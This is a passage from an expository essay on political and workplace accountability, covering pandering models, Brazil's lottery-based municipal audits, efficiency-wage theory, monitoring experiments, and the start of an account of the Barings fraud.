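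This restores the threat of removal but gives voters less control over it. Ferejohn's voters could set whatever standard got the most work out of an official. Voters who are choosing between people will remove an official only when his record makes him look worse than the alternative, and that standard may be a poor one for motivating officials. Reed (1994) showed in *A Retrospective Voting Model With Heterogeneous Politicians* that voters usually have to give up some performance to get better politicians, or accept worse politicians to get better performance. Acharya and colleagues describe one form of the problem. If competent politicians are rare and voters have finally found one, they may face a long run of failures if they remove her, so they have more to lose by carrying out the threat that would make her work harder.

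Voters who look ahead may also remove an incumbent whose record suggests that he is better than the average politician. This happens in some of the equilibria that Kartik and colleagues found, because an opportunist with a good reputation may be more inclined to put in little effort than a newly elected one.

### When fear of removal makes conduct worse

In the models so far, an official who fears losing his job works harder, which is what voters want. But officials also make decisions, and an official may know better than the voters which decision is right. If voters judge him by his choice before they can see how it turned out, he may choose whatever makes him look good.

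Suppose a leader has to choose between two policies. Voters think there is a 0.7 probability that one of them, the popular policy, is right. Half of leaders are able and always know which policy is right. The other half are weak and get advice that points to the right policy 75% of the time, which is better than the voters' guess. Everyone wants the right policy, but leaders also want voters to think them able. Voters must decide whether to re-elect the leader before they learn how the policy worked.

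If all leaders did what they thought best, able ones would choose the unpopular policy 30% of the time, because that is how often it is right. Weak leaders, following their advice, would choose it 40% of the time, correctly in 22.5% of cases (0.3 × 0.75) and mistakenly in 17.5% (0.7 × 0.25). Because weak leaders would choose it more often, voters who saw an unpopular choice would lower their estimate of the chance that the leader is able from 50% to 43%. Voters who saw a popular choice would raise it to 54%.

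When a weak leader's advice favours the unpopular policy, there is a 56% chance that the advice is right (0.225 ÷ 0.4), so voters would want him to follow it if they knew what he knew. But following it would damage his reputation, so he will choose the popular policy if he cares enough about his job. This is pandering in a strict sense, because to please voters he goes against his own judgment of what is good for them. They reward him for it even though they are reasoning correctly from what they can see.

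A weak leader will not ignore unpopular advice every time. If weak leaders never made unpopular choices, an unpopular choice would prove that a leader was able, and weak leaders would start making them to gain the credit. In equilibrium, they ignore unpopular advice just often enough to remove this temptation. Weak leaders who care only about reputation ignore it a quarter of the time. They then choose the unpopular policy 30% of the time, as able leaders do, so voters learn nothing about a leader from his choice.

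The direct harm in this example is small, since weak leaders are right 73.75% of the time instead of 75%. The loss of information seems worse, because voters can no longer use these decisions to remove weak leaders. Gersen and Stephenson (2014) point out both kinds of harm in *Over-Accountability*, which has an example of pandering with the same structure.

They also give an example in which the direct harm is much larger. An American Secretary of Transportation must decide whether to require rear-facing cameras in new cars, and the requirement is as likely to be right as wrong. Half of secretaries serve the car industry and never regulate. The rest are public-spirited and know the right answer. If the public-spirited secretaries always chose the right answer, 75% of all decisions would be right. But the President would then know that a secretary who regulates is public-spirited, and would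 see only a one-in-three chance that one who declines is. If public-spirited secretaries care enough about their jobs, they will regulate every time, even when it is a bad idea. Only 50% of decisions will then be right, so the President would get better decisions by promising never to dismiss anyone.

The political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts gave the best-known account of pandering by leaders in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001). They also found the opposite fault, in which a leader makes an unpopular choice he believes is wrong in order to appear to have independent judgment. Gersen and Stephenson call this posturing. They add that an official may persist with a failing policy because changing course would mean admitting a mistake.

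### What voters need to see

In the two-policy example, leaders stop pandering if voters learn how the policy worked before they vote. An able leader is never wrong, so a leader whose policy fails must be weak, and one whose policy succeeds has a 57% chance of being able. A weak leader is therefore most likely to keep his job if he chooses the policy most likely to succeed, so he follows the advice he receives.

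A weak leader in this example will follow unpopular advice even if voters might not learn the result before the election, as long as the chance that they will is above about 61%. This assumes that a leader's chance of re-election rises in proportion to his reputation. Shotts argues more generally, in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011), that an unpopular choice carries a heavier burden of proof, and that a leader will avoid it if the public is unlikely to find out whether he was right.

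Pandering should therefore be more common when an election is near and for policies that take a long time to work. Some evidence supports the first prediction. Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* reports that Canes-Wrone and Shotts found American presidents respond most to public opinion as re-election approaches. Presidents whose approval ratings were well above or well below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions, presumably because the first group had support to spare and the second had little left to lose. But a president who follows public opinion before an election may agree with it or may see following it as his duty, so responsiveness alone does not show pandering.

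In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat drew a conclusion for open government by distinguishing information about an agent's actions from information about their results. Information about results generally helps the principal, but information about actions can hurt, because an agent who knows that people are watching his choices may ignore what he privately knows and do what they expect of a capable person. In the example, voters would be better off seeing only whether things had gone well, and not which policy the leader had picked.

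This weakens Bentham's case for having officials publish nearly everything. His argument still holds for theft, since a thief's private knowledge is of no use to the public and no harm is done if publicity stops him from acting on it. It is weaker for decisions that call for judgment. For example, a central banker whose every remark is public may keep quiet about a doubt that her colleagues ought to hear.

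A more drastic remedy is to make some officials hard to remove. Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge*, compare officials who face re-election with officials who do not, whom they call judges. Re-election lets the public remove bad officials and discipline the others, but it can also make officials pander to majority opinion and neglect the welfare of minorities. Judges have no such motive, but the public cannot remove a bad one. Gersen and Stephenson also consider keeping the accountable official and adding an overseer who can correct her decisions, but warn that oversight can sometimes make the distortion worse.

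Whether removal improves conduct on balance depends on what voters are trying to control. In *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, Kartik and Van Weelden (2018) modelled officials who can serve at most two terms and so can seek re-election only after their first. If the wish for re-election mostly makes officials work harder and steal less, a newcomer will behave better than someone in his final term, and incumbents should find it harder to win. If it mostly makes them pander, voters may prefer a final-term official whose views they know differ from their own to a newcomer, because the final-term official no longer panders.

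Kartik and Van Weelden think this may help to explain why incumbents have an advantage in the United States, Canada and Western Europe, while several studies have found a disadvantage in India, Brazil, Zambia and Eastern Europe. Where corruption is common, the prospect of re-election probably does more good by restraining it than harm by encouraging pandering. There are many other possible explanations, including the money and name recognition that incumbents have in rich countries. But the threat of removal ought to work best against misconduct like corruption, because voters want less of it whatever the conditions, and evidence from Brazilian mayors suggests that the threat does reduce corruption.

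## Brazil's randomly audited mayors

Brazil's federal government gives municipalities large sums for schools, clinics and sanitation, and elected mayors decide with their local councils how to spend the money. There was little federal oversight of this spending until 2003, when the government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva created an audit office, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU). The CGU began to pick municipalities by public lottery and inspect their use of federal funds. Because the lottery determined which mayors the CGU audited and when, economists have used the programme to study how mayors respond to the risks of exposure and of losing office.

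The CGU held its lotteries in Brasília alongside the national lottery, and invited journalists, political parties and citizens' groups to watch. It began with 26 municipalities and later drew 50 or 60 at a time. After each draw it sent 10 to 15 auditors to each municipality for a week or two. They went through the accounts of particular projects and checked whether the buildings and services existed. The CGU published their findings and sent them to prosecutors and the municipal council, so the mayor was no longer the only source of information about his conduct. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

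A municipality in the average state had about a 1.3% chance of being audited in any one lottery (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*). Over a mayor's four-year term, the chance ranged from 8.6% in Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro. Mayors could not work out their risk in advance because the number of lotteries depended on the federal budget and varied between one and seven a year.

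### How the money disappeared

Much of the theft involved contracts. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) describes a case in São Francisco do Conde, Bahia, where the municipality hired a firm called Mazda, without inviting other bids, to build about nine kilometres of road. Similar roads cost about 1 million reais. Mazda had no construction experience, so it paid another firm 1.8 million reais to do the work. Mazda charged the municipality 5 million reais and gave the mayor and his family an apartment worth 600,000 reais.

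In Capelinha, Minas Gerais, the municipality produced fake receipts for R$166,000 of medical goods, and the auditors found no record that the goods had ever been in stock. Elsewhere mayors paid firms that existed only on paper. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2009) also describes a rigged tender for school lunches in Itapetinga. Officials published each call for bids an hour before the deadline, and only a firm belonging to the mayor's brother bid in time. Of the first 496 municipalities that the CGU audited, 78% had at least one case of corruption.

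### What voters did with the reports

Ferraz and Finan studied 373 municipalities whose first-term mayors could run again in the October 2004 municipal elections. Some of the municipalities were audited before the election and others after it. By comparing mayors with the same number of reported violations in the two groups, Ferraz and Finan could see what difference it made for voters to know about the violations.

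In the 2006 draft of *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, mayors whose audits came before the election were on average 3.6 percentage points less likely to win another term, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But this average combined good reports with bad ones. In the published study, a report of two violations reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points, and a report of three reduced it by almost 14. In municipalities with one local radio station, two violations reduced the chance of re-election by 11 points, while in places with local radio a clean report raised it by 17. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and punished only the mayors who exceeded that level.

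This is good evidence that voters will dismiss a corrupt official when they learn of his corruption, but the threat to mayors was still weak. About 40% of eligible mayors normally won re-election, so a mayor with three violations may still have had about a one-in-four chance. In Bahia the risk of an audit over a whole term was only 12.5%, so the prospect of losing 14 points if audited lowered his overall chance of re-election by less than 2 points, and few mayors would give up much money to avoid that.

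Voters may also have stopped responding to the audits. In the working-paper version of *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016) found no sign that voters punished corrupt mayors at the 2008 elections. By then the CGU was posting its full reports instead of the short summaries that journalists and voters had found much easier to use. However, audits became rarer after that election, so the test had fewer mayors to compare and could have missed a real effect.

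Experiments elsewhere give further reason for doubt. Thad Dunning and colleagues (2019) coordinated seven trials, in six countries, of giving voters information about their politicians before an election. On average, they found no effect on votes, whether the news was good or bad. In one trial, in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, voters received flyers saying whether auditors had approved their mayor's accounts. The results may differ from those of 2004 because of how the news spread. Each flyer reached one household, whereas in 2004 radio stations broadcast the audit reports to whole towns at once and rival candidates campaigned on them. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, a challenger publicised the audit on a large screen in the town centre and won by 200 votes.

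### Mayors in their last term

Brazilian mayors can serve two terms in a row and must then sit out at least one, so a second-term mayor has much less to lose at the next election. Ferraz and Finan compared first-term and second-term mayors in the early audits. Second-term mayors had misappropriated 7.4% of the audited money, and first-term mayors 2 percentage points less, a difference of 27%. After adjusting for other differences between the mayors and their municipalities, the gap was 2.7 points, or about R$148,000 for an average municipality. Fear of the auditors is unlikely to explain the gap, because the programme came as a surprise and the auditors were examining money that mayors had already spent.

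The gap was almost 10 points in municipalities with no local media, but only 1.4 points in those with a radio station or newspaper. It was also small where there was a public prosecutor. This may seem surprising, since elections should discipline mayors best where voters are well informed. Ferraz and Finan explain that a corrupt mayor gains little by behaving well in his first term if voters are likely to find out what he is like anyway, so he has little reason to wait before stealing. Informed voters also remove more corrupt mayors, so fewer of them reach a second term. Both effects narrow the gap, so a small gap does not mean that accountability has failed.

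First-term mayors who were sure of winning also behaved much like second-term ones. The gap between the two groups was 8.8 points where the mayor's party held 9% of council seats, and there was no gap where it held 55%.

The gap does not seem to arise because second-term mayors have had four more years to learn how to steal. If experience were the cause, the gap should have shrunk when Ferraz and Finan compared them only with first-term mayors who had held the office some years earlier, but it grew to 3.9 points. It also does not seem to arise because people who are good at winning elections are also good at stealing. Second-term mayors were still about 4 points more corrupt than first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and the gap was 3 to 4 points between municipalities where the sitting mayor had narrowly won in 2000 and those where he had narrowly lost.

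Second-term mayors who ran for higher office in 2006 had misappropriated 4.9 points less than those who did not. This fits the idea that mayors behave better when they need votes, and differences in experience do not easily explain it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because only about 9% of mayors ran, and those with bad audits may have decided not to run.

The published version of the study (2011) estimates that the prospect of re-election reduced corruption by US$160 million across Brazil. But the auditors found no corruption in more than 90% of the money that second-term mayors handled. The politicians in Barro's and Ferejohn's models would have taken everything they could in their last term. Real mayors could still go to prison or want another post later, and many were presumably honest.

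Other research suggests that officials work harder when they can run again. Avis and colleagues cite de Janvry, Finan and Sadoulet (2012), who found that Bolsa Escola, a Brazilian programme that paid families to keep their children in school, performed much better under mayors who could seek re-election. Aruoba and colleagues estimated that the possibility of re-election raised the share of American governors who made a high effort in their first term by 13 percentage points. Sieg and Yoon (2016) estimated that term limits in American states reduced voters' welfare by 6%, as the losses outweighed any benefit from removing entrenched politicians.

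### What mayors learn from an audit

In 2018, Avis, Ferraz and Finan published a study of how an audit affects a municipality afterwards. Nobody can measure corruption in places the CGU never visits, so they used municipalities its lottery had picked more than once. In each lottery, they compared these with municipalities facing their first audit. Those audited before had 8% less corruption. An audit also made later legal action, meaning a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, 20% more likely.

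The second figure reflects a small absolute increase. About 3% of municipalities without an audit faced legal action in a given year, and an audit added about half a percentage point. J-PAL's research summary, *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, puts this at roughly 30 extra legal actions on a base of 140. Nearly all of the increase was in municipalities that were the seat of a judicial district.

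It is odd that a past audit mattered, since it did not make another one more likely. The CGU even left a municipality out of the next few lotteries after auditing it. Avis and colleagues think that mayors did not know the true odds and judged them from experience, much as people buy flood insurance after a flood. Mayors also seem to have learned from nearby audits. In municipalities with an AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by about 7.5%, but there was no such effect where there were no local media. In March 2010 the police arrested the mayor of Satubinha, in Maranhão, after an audit. According to a local activist's blog, the mayor of nearby São Bento left on a small plane when the news came on the radio.

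Mayors might instead have learned to hide their thefts better. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that the mix of embezzlement, contract fraud and overcharging did not change after an audit, and that mayors did not move spending into areas where theft was less common. Auditors also did not find less corruption when they returned to the same areas of spending. These tests would not detect a mayor who kept using fake receipts but had learned to make better ones. If mayors had become more careful with paperwork, though, auditors would probably have found fewer procedural faults, and they found about as many as before. Concealment may explain some of the 8%, but probably not most of it.

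### Fear of voters and fear of the courts

An audit could reduce corruption by making mayors more afraid of voters, or more afraid of the police, the courts and disgrace. It could also help voters to remove the worst mayors, or encourage better people to run. Avis and colleagues first tried to separate these effects by comparing groups of mayors in which only some of them could operate:

| Who had the past audit | What could have reduced corruption | Reduction |
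|---|---|---|
| The same mayor, earlier in the same term | Fear of voters or of the courts | 12.7% |
| A mayor who then won re-election | The same fears, and voters' choice of better mayors | 14.9% |
| A predecessor who could not run again | The same fears, and better candidates | 12.2% |

The second figure is only 2.2 points higher than the first, and the third is no higher, so most of the reduction seems to have come from fear. Second-term mayors, who could not run for re-election, responded to an audit about as much as first-term mayors did, which suggests that mayors mainly feared the courts. But the samples were small, and the effect of voters choosing better mayors could be as large as 15 points.

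Avis and colleagues estimated the size of each effect by fitting a model of mayors and voters to 839 audits. In the model, mayors judge the chance of an audit from their own past audits and, if they have local media, those of their neighbours. The researchers calculated how much corruption there would be if audits did not make legal action more likely, and estimated that this extra legal risk reduces corruption by 13.8%. They repeated the calculation without the information that audits give voters, and found that fear of losing an election reduces corruption by another 5.3%. The removal of bad mayors contributes less than 0.1%, partly because few mayors in the sample had won re-election after an audit.

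These add up to 19.2%, and the legal part is 72% of the total. The total is larger than 8% because it is measured against a hypothetical in which audits have no consequences for anyone, whereas the 8% comes from comparing mayors who all knew that the programme existed. The 2016 working paper put the share due to costs other than losing an election at 94%, but it used a simpler model and only 319 audits. J-PAL gives 72% as the finding of the published research. That figure is also uncertain, since the legal effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 27%.

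In the notation of the shop example, most of the deterrence seems to have come from F, the penalty other than dismissal, and less from the value of the post. The courts can also punish a mayor even in his last term. But the two penalties overlap, because a mayor convicted of misconduct cannot run for any public office for at least five years. Some of the fear of the courts estimated in the model may therefore be fear of losing a political career.

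### How much the mayors stole

Ferraz and Finan estimated that municipalities lost about 6% of the federal money sent to them to corruption, or R$1.5 billion in 2002. Avis and colleagues estimated from a random sample of audit reports that mayors diverted 30% of audited funds.

The fivefold difference in measured corruption probably comes from the studies' different reports and definitions, rather than from mayors becoming that much more corrupt within a few years. Ferraz and Finan read the early reports themselves and counted fraud in tenders, diversion of funds and overcharging. In about a tenth of cases, the report gave no amount for a violation, and they counted the loss as zero. Avis and colleagues used later audits, which the CGU had classified by its own rules, and those rules produced far higher counts. The 2006 draft found fewer than two corrupt acts per municipality, while the later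 study found about 2.5 per inspected project, and auditors inspected about 25 projects in a typical municipality.

The value of the audits depends on how much mayors steal. Avis and colleagues calculated that a past audit saved an average municipality R$355,000 a year, before counting its effects on neighbours. If mayors stole 6% instead of 30%, the same 8% reduction in theft would save only about R$71,000.

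### Harsher penalties, more audits or higher pay

Avis and colleagues also used their models to estimate what other policies would do. The 2016 version simulated the first three changes below, and the 2017 version the others:

| Change | Fall in corruption, first-term mayors | Fall in corruption, second-term mayors |
|---|---|---|
| Costs other than losing office rise by 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Voters are 5 points more likely to detect corruption | 9% | 1% |
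| Office is worth more, by the amount an average mayor steals | 3% | none |
| The chance of an audit rises by 10 points | 14.6% | 9.3% |
| The penalty rises by 10% of the amount stolen | 9.8% | 9.7% |
| Every municipality has local radio | 2.4% | 1.3% |

Making the office more valuable does little to restrain mayors because voters rarely find out what they have taken. In the 2017 model, voters have a 1.5% chance of finding out without an audit and about a 10% chance with one.

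The large effect of harsher penalties is less convincing, because it follows mostly from how the researchers built the models. They measured corruption by the logarithm of the number of corrupt acts, and this logarithm averages about 4. In the 2016 model, raising the costs by 5% cuts the logarithm by roughly 5%, or 0.2, which means about a fifth fewer corrupt acts. The 2017 model already assumes a penalty of four times what the mayor took, plus a fixed amount. The increase in the table is from 400% to 410% of the amount taken, and it is hard to believe that real mayors would steal 10% less because of it.

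The estimate for more frequent audits is easier to check because the CGU ran an experiment in May 2009, when it told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of being audited by about 20 percentage points. Avis and colleagues report that Zamboni and Litschig (2015) found the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. For the same increase in risk, the model predicts falls of 28.5% for first-term mayors and 18.3% for second-term mayors, which is reasonably close.

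Olken's audits of Indonesian village roads reduced missing expenditure by roughly a third of a percent for each percentage point added to the chance of an audit, compared with 1% in Brazil. The first few points may deter the most, since a small risk is very different from none. An audit was probably also more likely to lead to punishment in Brazil, where the CGU classed almost three-quarters of the irregularities as corruption rather than bad procedure, and the police and prosecutors used its reports to build cases.

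Ferrali and Kim found in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that the senior officials who work under Brazil's mayors generally kept their jobs after an audit, even when the auditors had found strong evidence of corruption.

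## Telephone fundraisers whose reports were checked less often

It is hard to tell whether a Brazilian mayor fears voters, courts or auditors most, because mayors answer to all three, whereas most employees answer to a single employer. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) examines what employees do when their employer seems to be checking on them less. The employees telephoned people to ask for charitable donations. Their pay rose with the number of pledges they reported, so they could earn more by reporting pledges nobody had made. To catch false reports, the company called back some of the people who had supposedly agreed to give.

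For the experiment, the company varied the share of detected false pledges that it reported back to each of its sixteen call centres. Callers who heard about fewer false pledges had reason to think the company was catching fewer. It kept looking for them, though, so the researchers could also count the ones callers thought had gone unnoticed. Neither the callers nor their managers knew about the experiment, and they carried on with their ordinary work.

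Many of the callers cheated more when the risk of being caught seemed lower, but many others did not change their behavior. Those who thought the company treated them badly were more likely to cheat more when this risk seemed lower.

Nagin and colleagues tested what they call the "rational cheater" model, in which employees foresee the consequences of cheating and cheat whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. This is the same inequality as the shop manager's. The best-known theory of employment that uses it also includes a formula for how much an employer has to pay to keep such employees honest.

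### What an honest employee must stand to lose

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, imagine workers who either make the normal effort or make none. Their employer cannot judge effort from output, but sometimes catches a shirker in the act. It then fires him, because a pay cut would only make him more inclined to shirk. The model uses six quantities:

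- w is the wage per year.
- e is what a year's effort costs the worker, in money.
- q is the rate at which the employer catches someone who shirks. At 0.5 a year, a constant shirker lasts two years on average.
- b is the rate at which workers leave for other reasons, such as moving to another town.
- r is the rate at which the worker discounts the future.
- V is the value to him of being out of work, counting any benefits and the jobs he can expect to find later.

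A worker who shirks saves e a year and adds q to his yearly risk of losing the job. He will therefore work only if q times the value of the post, D, is at least e. That value comes from the surplus he earns each year. Being out of work is worth the equivalent of rV a year to him, so an honest worker's surplus is w − e − rV. He discounts it at the rate r and expects to lose it at the rate b, which gives D = (w − e − rV)/(r + b). Putting this into the requirement that qD be at least e, and rearranging, gives the no-shirking condition:

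**w ≥ rV + (r + b + q)e/q**

The right-hand side equals rV + e + (r + b)e/q. The first two terms compensate the worker for what he gives up outside the job and for his effort, and would be enough to get him to accept the job. The third term is an agency rent.

Suppose r is 0.05, b is 0.15 and e is 10, with money in thousands. If q is 0.5, the rent has to be 4 a year, which makes the post worth 20 to the worker. If q is 0.1, the rent has to be 20 a year, and the post is worth 100. Without rent, D is zero, and the worker will shirk even if his employer is certain to catch him, because he can do just as well elsewhere. The rent the employer must pay to keep him honest rises quickly as checking becomes rarer. This fits the small effect of a more valuable office in the simulations for Brazil.

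The rent a worker needs also depends on how long he stays. A temporary worker with b at 0.95 needs a rent of 20 even when q is 0.5, because he will probably be gone within a year or so. On this theory, call centres that hire many short-term staff would have to pay them a great deal or check on them constantly.

An employer does not control V, which depends on what other employers do. If they all pay a premium, a worker who loses one good job can quickly find another, and the premium stops deterring shirking. But firms hire fewer people at higher wages, so a fired worker has to wait for his next job, and in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model this wait restores the threat of dismissal. If there are no unemployment benefits, the wage has to exceed the cost of effort by (e/q)(b/u + r), where u is the unemployment rate. With q at 0.5 and the other numbers as before, this comes to 13 when a quarter of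 workers are unemployed, 31 when a tenth are, and 61 when a twentieth are, and at full employment no wage is high enough.

A premium of 61 for an effort that costs 10 is hard to believe. Real workers have more to lose than workers in the model, since they may have to move house or have skills that only one employer wants. A dismissal can also damage a worker's reputation, which Shapiro and Stiglitz left out by assuming that all workers are alike. They thought unemployment mattered most as discipline in low-paid, low-skilled manual work.

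### Making the employee put up the money

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, had already suggested a way to deter cheating without giving the agent a rent. Their agents are police officers and other enforcers who might take bribes. Suppose an officer can take a bribe of 12 and has a one-in-ten chance of exposure. If he is exposed, he gets no bribe and has only what he could earn elsewhere. By the formula in Olken's lecture, his pay has to exceed his outside earnings by 9 × 12, or 108, for honesty to be as good for him as corruption. The state could pay him that much and then charge him 108 for the job. He would gain nothing overall from becoming an officer, but once in the job he would still have 108 to lose. A bond or pension that he forfeits on dismissal works the same way.

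If the state checked less and the chance of exposure fell to one in a hundred, it could raise the fee to 1,188, but few recruits have that much money. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that borrowing it would not help much, because somebody who can go bankrupt does not have to fear losing a borrowed bond. Dickens and colleagues doubt that lack of money is the whole explanation. If it were, employers would take whatever savings new workers had, or pay them nothing at first, and they rarely do either.

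The employer's motive to make false accusations is also hard to remove, because outsiders usually cannot see how hard somebody worked. Even if forfeited bonds went to a third party, as when baseball teams give players' fines to charity, an employer could still threaten workers with forfeiture unless they accepted lower pay or worse conditions. Dickens and colleagues think this problem is real but probably not decisive. Workers should be readier to trust large, established firms with bonds, because those firms have reputations to protect. Such firms should therefore be able to pay less than others, but they pay more.

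An employer can also create a bond gradually by paying people less than they are worth at first and more later. Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, compare the withheld wages to a trust fund that the worker loses if he is fired. The fund starts empty, so if a worker needs 20 at stake to stay honest and his employer holds back 4 a year, he has a reason to shirk for the first five years. Akerlof and Katz show that in many cases it is cheaper to pay a premium from the start than to tolerate this early shirking. They also conclude that employers should watch newcomers most closely and check less as the fund grows. But as it grows, the employer is also more tempted to cheat the worker, since he can save money by firing him just before the high wages begin.

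Payments from workers to employers were so unusual in 1986 that a San Francisco newspaper reported it when TWA charged trainee flight attendants $250 to $1,000 for a course. Dickens and colleagues compare employment with renting. A bicycle rental shop relies on a deposit because it would struggle to refuse future service to customers who misuse the bicycles. Employers mostly behave like landlords, who often charge a little less than the market rent so that a good tenant has something to lose.

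### People who do not need watching

All these schemes treat employees as people who will cheat if they benefit. The political scientist John DiIulio disputed this in *Principled Agents*, a 1994 article on the American Federal Bureau of Prisons. He argued that many public servants do not shirk or steal even when they have little to gain by behaving well. According to The American Interest's summary, staff who share strong norms and feel bound to one another in effect monitor themselves, and will stay late and turn down better-paid work. This would help most in jobs where nobody can measure one person's contribution and incentive schemes therefore work badly. Hospitals, for instance, do not pay doctors by the piece and rely a good deal on their professional pride.

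*5270.7 Tells the Tale* (DiIulio, 1994), a shorter article on the same agency, describes how its staff punish prisoners who break the rules. Officers inevitably use discretion, but DiIulio found that discipline throughout the Bureau followed official policy. An associate warden who had worked in nearly a dozen federal prisons told him this consistency "takes some doing".

It is unclear how much of this compliance came from culture, since the Bureau could also promote staff who followed the policy and dismiss those who didn't. One way to tell conviction from fear is to reduce the risk of being caught and see whose behavior changes, as the fundraising company did.

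The results support both sides. The callers who cheated more behaved like the workers in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, and the company's managers could not safely have assumed that all their staff were principled. But if every caller had been a rational cheater with a job only just worth keeping, nearly all of them should have cheated more. Those who didn't were not necessarily honest. Some may not have noticed that the company was reporting fewer false pledges, or thought the risk was still too high. Others may already have been cheating as much as they wanted to.

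The link between cheating and how callers felt about the company is also hard to interpret, because the experiment did not vary how the company treated them. Resentment may have led some callers to cheat, but people who cheat also have a motive to decide that their employer deserves it. The experiment is good evidence that some employees respond to the risk of detection. It did not vary pay, so it is much weaker evidence that a more valuable job would have kept them honest.

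When only some workers would cheat, an employer may do better to tolerate the cheating than to deter it. Suppose a company has 100 callers and would have to pay each of them a premium of 4 a year to deter cheating, or 400 in total. Without the premium, 30 of them would cheat, and each would cost the company 10 a year. The company cannot tell in advance who the 30 are, so it would have to pay all 100. It does better to pay no premium and lose 300. This may explain some of the theft that firms tolerate. Dickens and colleagues also think that firms that cannot fully observe who is trustworthy will often find it unprofitable to deter everyone, and will spend money on background checks instead.

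Strong norms among staff, such as loyalty to one another, do not always benefit the employer. Akerlof and Katz retell a case from Gerald Mars's study of dockers in St John's, Newfoundland. One gang arranged for two crates of men's suits to fall so that the loss could be blamed on an accident. A forklift driver then stacked other cargo to block the superintendent's view and form a changing room where the men could try on the suits. They left wearing thirteen of the suits under their own clothes.

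Olken describes a simple model of how such habits can sustain themselves. Suppose an official's chance of exposure equals the share of his colleagues who are honest, and a bribe is worth the difference between his pay and what he could earn elsewhere. He then gains by taking bribes only if more than half of his colleagues take them. Two offices with the same pay and rules will therefore stay as they are, even if one is honest and the other corrupt. A temporary crackdown could have a permanent effect if it were severe enough to make most officials in a corrupt office honest.

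### When checking costs goodwill

If some employees are honest because they feel well treated, an employer might make them less honest by showing that it distrusts them. Economists call this crowding out. Dickens and colleagues feared that harsh penalties would antagonise honest workers. They cite Richard Titmuss's 1971 book on blood donation, which argued that paying donors can undermine their moral reasons for giving.

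Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). One participant decided how much to do for another, at a cost to himself. The other could either leave the decision to him or impose a minimum first. Most of those facing a minimum did less than they would have done without one. Many who reacted this way said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. But it also stopped selfish participants from doing nothing, so the person who imposed it was not always worse off.

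In the fundraising experiment, the callers who responded to lighter monitoring cheated more, so it does not show that lighter monitoring earns goodwill. But it is not a fair test of crowding out, because the company never told its callers that it had decided to trust them. They learned only that it seemed to be catching fewer false pledges, which could just as well have looked like carelessness.

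Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder came closer to a fair test in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2016). They hired students to identify euro coins, checked some students' work and penalised their mistakes. The checks improved the work only when the penalties were harsh. Under both harsh and mild penalties, the checks also made students much less punctual, though lateness was not penalised. About a tenth of the students stole coins, and monitoring made no difference to that. Belot and Schröder think the students were retaliating for being distrusted. People who depend on their employer may be slower to retaliate than these students, who were in a short-term job.

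Monitoring had better results in restaurants. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee, in *Cleaning House* (2015), followed 392 restaurants belonging to five companies that introduced software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and productivity rose, mostly because existing workers changed their behaviour, not because they were replaced. Any offence the software caused honest waiters did not outweigh its benefits. The companies chose when to adopt the software, so the comparison is less secure than a randomised one, but it comes from real jobs in which employees had wages and tips to lose.

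Checking can also shift misconduct to activities that nobody checks. Audits of Indonesian village roads reduced missing expenditure, but Olken found that they increased the hiring of relatives, which the auditors did not examine. In audited villages, the chance that a household related to the head of the project had someone in a paid job on the road rose by 12 to 14 percentage points relative to other households, and on average about 30% of households had such a job. Relatives may have been hired because they were reliable, but relatives of village officials were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled work, which looks more like favouritism.

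An employer can reduce the need for checking by changing what it pays for. The fundraisers had a reason to invent pledges only because the company paid them by the number they reported. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (Flory, Leibbrandt and List, 2016) examined more than 6,500 calls to donors by more than 80 workers under different contracts. Paying workers based on their performance relative to one another made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also led to considerable cheating, and some workers sabotaged their colleagues.

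## Two bank frauds: Barings and Wells Fargo

Like the telephone fundraisers, employees at Barings and Wells Fargo supplied the figures their employers used to judge them, but their frauds did far more damage. Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 after a trader in Singapore had spent two and a half years hiding losses from it. At Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, thousands of branch staff opened accounts that customers had not agreed to. The threat of dismissal was often too weak to prevent misconduct in the cases described so far, but at these banks it probably caused some of it, because employees who honestly reported bad results could expect to lose their jobs.

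### How Nick Leeson hid his losses

In 1992 Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings' new futures business in Singapore. A futures contract commits its holder to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Contracts on Japan's Nikkei share index traded in both Singapore and Osaka, sometimes at slightly different prices, and Leeson's main job became buying in the cheaper market while selling in the more expensive one. This practice, called arbitrage, earns little on each contract but carries little risk, because a loss on one exchange comes with a gain on the other.

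Leeson also made unauthorised bets on which way prices would move and kept them in an account numbered 88888. Brown and Steenbeek, in *Doubling*, a study of his trading, report that he opened it on 3 July 1992, two days after the Singapore exchange admitted Barings as a member. Officially it was an error account, which traders use for small mistakes that they clear up the same day. Within a week he had given instructions to leave the account out of the office's reports on market activity.

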